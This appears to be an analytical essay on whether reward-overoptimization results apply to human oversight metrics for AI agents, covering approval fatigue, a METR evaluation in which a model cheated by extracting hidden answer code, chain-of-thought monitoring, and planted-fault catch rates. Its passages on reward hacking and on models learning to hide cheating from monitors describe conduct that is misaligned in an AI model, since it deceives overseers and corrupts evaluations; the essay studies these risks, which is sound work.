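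Anthropic tested attention more directly by showing each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, refusing all of the dangerous ones instead of 13.6% would lower the approval rate by less than 0.09 percentage points. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, which could produce the same pattern. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check by default.

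People who are careful in one kind of oversight are not always careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Such approval was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems. This may be because people who approve freely run into more problems, rather than because knowing the risks made them careless. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

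Interruptions are an equally ambiguous measure of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for moments when they need to step in.

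Experienced users may interrupt more turns because they watch the agent more closely, but the rate could also rise because their turns are longer. If new users interrupt 5% of turns with ten actions each, and experienced users interrupt 9% of turns with 20 actions each, experienced users interrupt less often per action. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with faults. In 32% of cases users supplied missing context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the drop probably reflects a better agent, at least in part. Judging whether oversight improved would require records of the errors that users missed.

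### Three results from one evaluation

METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

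| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four tasks are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, how cheating is counted determines whether the horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks.

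None of the three ways to score attempts in which the model cheated shows what it could have done honestly. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task properly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for finding a loophole. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats, so the evaluation does not establish that OpenAI's training caused the cheating.

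A time horizon measures capability, not oversight, but here its value depended on how well METR could spot cheating. The number of detected cheating attempts is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

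### Keeping a monitoring signal out of training

One reason METR gave for this reassurance was that OpenAI had not trained the model against its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Monitors can read this text for signs of cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. The same month, it reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable.

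Graders are kept away from this text because a model can satisfy them in two ways. Suppose a model cheats in ten of 100 runs and writes about it in nine of those ten, so a monitor flags nine. If training penalizes those nine, the model can stop cheating or stop writing about it. If it only stops writing about it, the monitor flags no runs while the model still cheats in ten. Sealed audits hide test cases from the party being measured for a similar reason.

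Keeping chains of thought from graders removes direct pressure on the monitoring signal, but developers can still select on it. If a company trained ten versions of a model and released the one with the fewest flagged runs, it would be applying best-of-n to the monitor's score, even though no grader had seen a chain of thought. This is an inference from the work on selection, and METR's evaluation does not show whether any developer selects models this way.

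## Which assumptions fail when the proxy is an oversight metric

Applying the work on reward proxies to a monitor's flags or a reviewer's catch rate requires assumptions that fit a training run better than they fit an organization. The table covers seven of them. No result depends on all seven, so when one assumption fails, some conclusions no longer follow but others still do.

| Assumption | Results that need it | Does it hold for a reward model? | Does it hold for an oversight metric? |
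|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy function stays fixed | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems; Marklund and colleagues' bound on bits | Yes, until developers retrain it | Often not: the company can change the test, and managers can make it easier |
| The target stays fixed | Nearly all the proofs, and the experiments with gold models | Exactly with a gold model, roughly with human ratings | No: as the AI system improves, the same review procedure may stop fewer harmful faults |
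| There is a reference policy and a measurable distance from it | Gao and colleagues' curves; Laidlaw and colleagues' bound; quantilizers | Yes, from the model's output probabilities | Only for an automated search over procedures, not for people |
| The error on a given case does not depend on the optimizer | Proofs about selection; Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule | Yes, although training seeks out outputs with large errors | Not if reviewers or the AI agent learn how the test works |
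| A gold standard is available for checking | The overoptimization experiments; any bound that uses a measured correlation or error | In experiments, yes; in practice, developers rely on human judgement | Partly, through audits, covert tests and later incidents |
| Gains in measured attributes come at the expense of unmeasured ones | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems; Holmström and Milgrom's model | Often plausible | Contested |
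| A single optimizer pushes without limit | Theorems about what happens "eventually" or at extreme scores | Roughly: one algorithm applies strong but finite pressure | Not for managers and reviewers, but nearly for an AI agent trained on the score |

### Whether the score measures oversight to begin with

Most of these results also assume that the score tracks the target before anyone optimizes it. Social scientists call this *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

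One way to check validity is to see whether scores for the same concept agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently. In one bias benchmark, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. The benchmark's accuracy ranking was closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

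Benchmarks also agreed more when they shared a scoring format. In a regression on both kinds of similarity, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When Desai and colleagues divided formats only into scoring by a language-model judge and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. This suggests that if a language-model judge produces two of a company's oversight scores, agreement between them is weak confirmation of either, though the study ranked models rather than overseers. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because a concept like safety may have several parts that vary separately.

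Some obvious oversight scores seem to have little validity even before anyone optimizes them. Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people supervising AI agents. When oversight failed, participants had run tests and inspected outputs but had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A company that optimized reviewers' activity or confidence might never see the early gains in actual oversight that overoptimization curves begin with.

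### Scores that change what they measure

Proofs about selection treat each review procedure's real catch rate as given, but publishing a score can change that rate even if nobody tries to game the score. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast influences the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. In the 1950s, other scholars replied that a published forecast can in principle still come true. A public prediction ŷ causes an outcome y = R(ŷ), where R is the response function. If ŷ and y both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, at least one public prediction comes true, because the graph of R has to meet the line y = ŷ.

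Suppose the software company's reviewers catch 80% of harmful faults when nobody publishes a forecast. If the company publishes one, managers cut review time when the forecast is high, and the catch rate becomes 0.9 − 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast catch rate. A forecast of 80% then leads to a catch rate of 50%. If the company keeps revising its forecast to match the latest catch rate, the rate moves to 65%, then 57.5%, and settles at 60%. The forecast is then perfectly accurate, but the catch rate is 20 percentage points lower than it was without a forecast.

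The revisions settle at 60% because each one halves the remaining distance. If the catch rate changed by more than the forecast did, each revision would land further from 60%. Similarly, repeatedly retraining a model converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the resulting stable points to echo chambers, because data collected there never contradict the model.

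In the forecasting example, the forecast matches the outcome perfectly, so this is not a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The target has still fallen, and a company that only checked whether its score was still accurate would miss the damage. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise warns against seeing performative prediction as just a repackaging of Goodhart's law. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that well-calibrated predictions always exist when predictions influence outcomes, and can always be found, but are not always desirable.

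A model can become more accurate by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error after deployment into its error on the existing data and the change that deployment causes. They call reducing the first part *learning* and reducing the second part *steering*. Suppose a score predicts each team's real catch rate with an average error of 10 points on old data. After the company publishes the score, every team adopts the same checklist, their catch rates become more similar, and the error falls to 4 points. The 6-point improvement comes entirely from steering, and users may be no safer.

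People and AI agents can also manipulate a score deliberately. A bonus gives programmers a motive to do this, but an AI agent with goals of its own could do it even if nobody's pay depended on the score.

### Checks that depend on the same reviewers

The thing an oversight metric stands for can also change during training. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators caught a smaller share of faulty programs after the model was trained. A company can keep its test current by planting faults copied from the newest model's work, but only those that somebody has noticed.

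The retrospectives that Chan and colleagues recommend have a related weakness. The company might estimate its real catch rate by dividing the number of faults reviewers caught by the number it eventually found. Suppose there are 100 harmful faults. Careful reviewers catch 60 and later find ten of the remaining 40 while investigating incidents, so the measured rate is 60/70, or 86%. If the same people become careless at both reviewing and investigating, they might catch 30 and later find only five of the remaining 70. The measured rate is then 30/35, still 86%, although the real rate has fallen from 60% to 30%.

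A gold model in an experiment avoids this problem because its verdicts don't change when the proxy gets worse. Planted faults also avoid it because the company knows how many it planted, but the company must then show that planted faults resemble real ones. Formal guarantees tend not to cover corrupted checks. Burnat and Davidson, for example, exclude parties that tamper with the ground-truth labels or negotiate over the audit's rules.

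### Attention to planted and unplanted targets

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to a catch rate only if reviewers can find more planted faults by neglecting other kinds of fault. Laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) bear on this condition. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and the experiments tested whether planting extra targets, followed by feedback, would help.

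In one experiment, students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. For 67 of the students, every planted target was the same letter. They became better at finding that letter in ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 1%. Their detection of the other letter fell by 0.16 standard deviations, which could be chance or a small real loss.

A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. When no target was present, they looked at about 17 of the 24 items with planting and 16 without it, but planting made them look first at items that resembled the more frequently planted kind. Attention therefore shifted much as the theorem assumes. But the students also got better at finding the other kind, which made up only a fifth of the planted targets.

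The evidence suggests that planting several kinds of target does not cause a large trade-off, but also that it has no benefit for kinds that nobody plants. The students received course credit for taking part, so the experiments do not show what effect a bonus would have had. Letters on a screen are also much simpler than code, where a reviewer may need different skills to find different faults.

### Weak optimizers and changeable metrics

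A manager who compares ten review procedures and keeps the one with the best catch rate applies at most 1.40 nats of optimization. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed error, selecting the best of ten did about as well as with normal error, and the damage appeared only in much larger searches. Most organizations never compare that many of their own procedures.

A company can also change or withhold the metric. Manheim discusses secrecy, randomization, using several metrics at once and choosing the metric after the work is done. Suppose the company lists ten kinds of fault and waits until the end of the quarter to draw at random the two that will count. A reviewer who prepares for only two kinds has a 1 in 45 chance of picking the right pair. But the draw gives reviewers no added reason to look for unlisted faults, and it delays their feedback. Manheim also warns that secrecy can make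 a metric seem unfair and damage trust.

Several weak optimizers can add up to a stronger one. If managers plant easier faults while reviewers learn to recognize the company's style of planting, both raise the catch rate. If the company trains its AI agent on the catch rate, the optimization pressure could be as strong as in any experiment with a reward model, even if managers do little to raise the rate themselves.

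### The case for carrying the results over

A company that picks the highest of many noisy catch rates will tend to overestimate the winner, as it would with any other noisy score, and any catch rate it can practically collect omits something that matters. The AI agents that searched for a higher PGR found ways to raise it without learning anything from the weak supervisor, the kind of failure one would expect from the work on rewards. Optimization that is weak now may also not stay weak. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when the range of things AI agents can optimize grows faster than human oversight, measured rewards can improve while the underlying reality gets worse.

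This argument is convincing as a warning that high scores can mislead, but much weaker as a prediction that oversight will get worse. Oversight gets worse only under some further condition, such as a trade-off with unmeasured work, a heavy-tailed error in the metric, or reviewers who learn to recognize the test. Without any such condition, choosing procedures by a noisy measure of the catch rate can keep raising the true catch rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* offers an economic argument and does not measure a decline in oversight. The published numbers apply to oversight even less well than the warning does, because Gao and colleagues fitted their constants to particular reward models. A company can't use those curves to work out how large a bonus is safe.

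### The case against, and evidence from airports

Airports have used a planted-fault score for years. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security screener notices them. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. These scores are therefore a test of whether attaching consequences to a measure always makes it worthless.

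Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher scores did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which is equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. The result is valuable because an earlier study they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, but it comes from a single airport.

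The score did overstate real detection. Screeners found 79% of items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. This may be partly because some planted images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners said that some images looked artificial and that others showed a weapon where no terrorist would put it because it would be too easy to find.

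Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images. As more screeners approached the maximum, the score distinguished less well between them. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, but in the last half-year it took 189. The analysis fits one relationship between scores and covert tests for the whole period, so it can't show whether that relationship weakened. It also doesn't compare airports that attach different consequences to the score.

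This evidence counts strongly against the claim that a planted-fault score loses its value as soon as it has consequences. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because smugglers get little feedback on which bags a screener finds suspicious, whereas developers might train an agent on thousands of review decisions. Buser and colleagues could also check the score against covert tests, and they advise airports not to replace those tests with planted images.

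### The planted-fault score without consequences

Suppose the software company uses its score only to learn which kinds of fault reviewers miss. Programmers see the combined results, and neither pay nor release decisions depend on them. The company can change the planted faults whenever they become too familiar, and managers gain nothing by making them easier, so changing the proxy does little harm. But the target still changes with each version of the AI agent, so a score of 80% may mean a different level of protection this year than it did last year.

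With almost no optimization, the company doesn't need a reference policy or a way to measure the distance from it, and theorems about unlimited optimization don't apply. Programmers have little reason to study the style of the planted faults. The laboratory results suggest that planting faults will help programmers notice similar ones without much loss elsewhere. The AI agent could still learn about the test if its developers trained it on review records that included planted faults, so the company should remove those records from the training data.

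The main risk is that the score was never a good measure of oversight. To check this, the company needs evidence about real faults that doesn't depend on its own reviewers' diligence, such as outside experts' findings on a sample of changes. Using the score to choose between procedures adds another risk, because the winner's score can overstate how well it works. This risk is small if managers compare only ten procedures, but they should still test the winner on new faults before relying on its score.

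### The planted-fault score with pay and releases at stake

Now suppose programmers earn a bonus for the catch rate, and the company drops its second review once the rate reaches 90%. Managers who want faster releases then have a reason to plant easier faults, so somebody else should control the test. A more capable agent could also produce subtler faults without lowering the catch rate, because the planted faults would stay the same. The company would then keep releasing changes after one review.

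Programmers also have a reason to tell each other what planted faults look like. If they do, records from before the bonus no longer show how well the score tracks real faults, which removes the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues' bound requires. The company also can't measure how far the bonus has moved its reviewers from their usual behaviour. If reviewers must divide their attention between planted and unfamiliar faults, Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that the bonus will draw it away from the unfamiliar ones. Programmers, managers and possibly the agent's training all push the score upward, and their combined pressure, though limited, may be enough to worsen the oversight that the score is meant to measure.

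With invented numbers, the two cases might compare as follows:

| | Score only informs | Pay and releases depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | 80% | 95% |
| Real faults caught in first review, out of 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Second review | Catches half of the rest | Dropped |
| Real faults that reach users | 15 | 40 |

If the bonus weakened the first review but the company kept the second, 20 faults would reach users. If the first review stayed as good as before but the company dropped the second, 30 would. In this example, acting on the score does more damage than gaming it, and the company could prevent the greater damage by keeping the second review whatever the score.

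A bonus for catches alone also rewards suspicion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring as a signal-detection task, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same theory to language models that act as overseers. The theory measures the ability to tell bad cases from good ones as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose the bonus raises reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 90%, and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. In both cases d′ is 2.12, so they have become quicker to reject changes but no better at judging them. Among 1,000 changes of which 50 are harmful, they stop five more harmful ones and reject 95 more sound ones. The company may consider this worthwhile, but it shouldn't pay for it as an improvement in skill.

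The company would need its own version of the airport's covert tests to notice real catch rates falling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, it would have to test reviewers on about 350 realistic faults before introducing the bonus and another 350 afterwards. It should keep the results out of the bonus calculation, so that programmers have no extra reason to learn what these faults look like.
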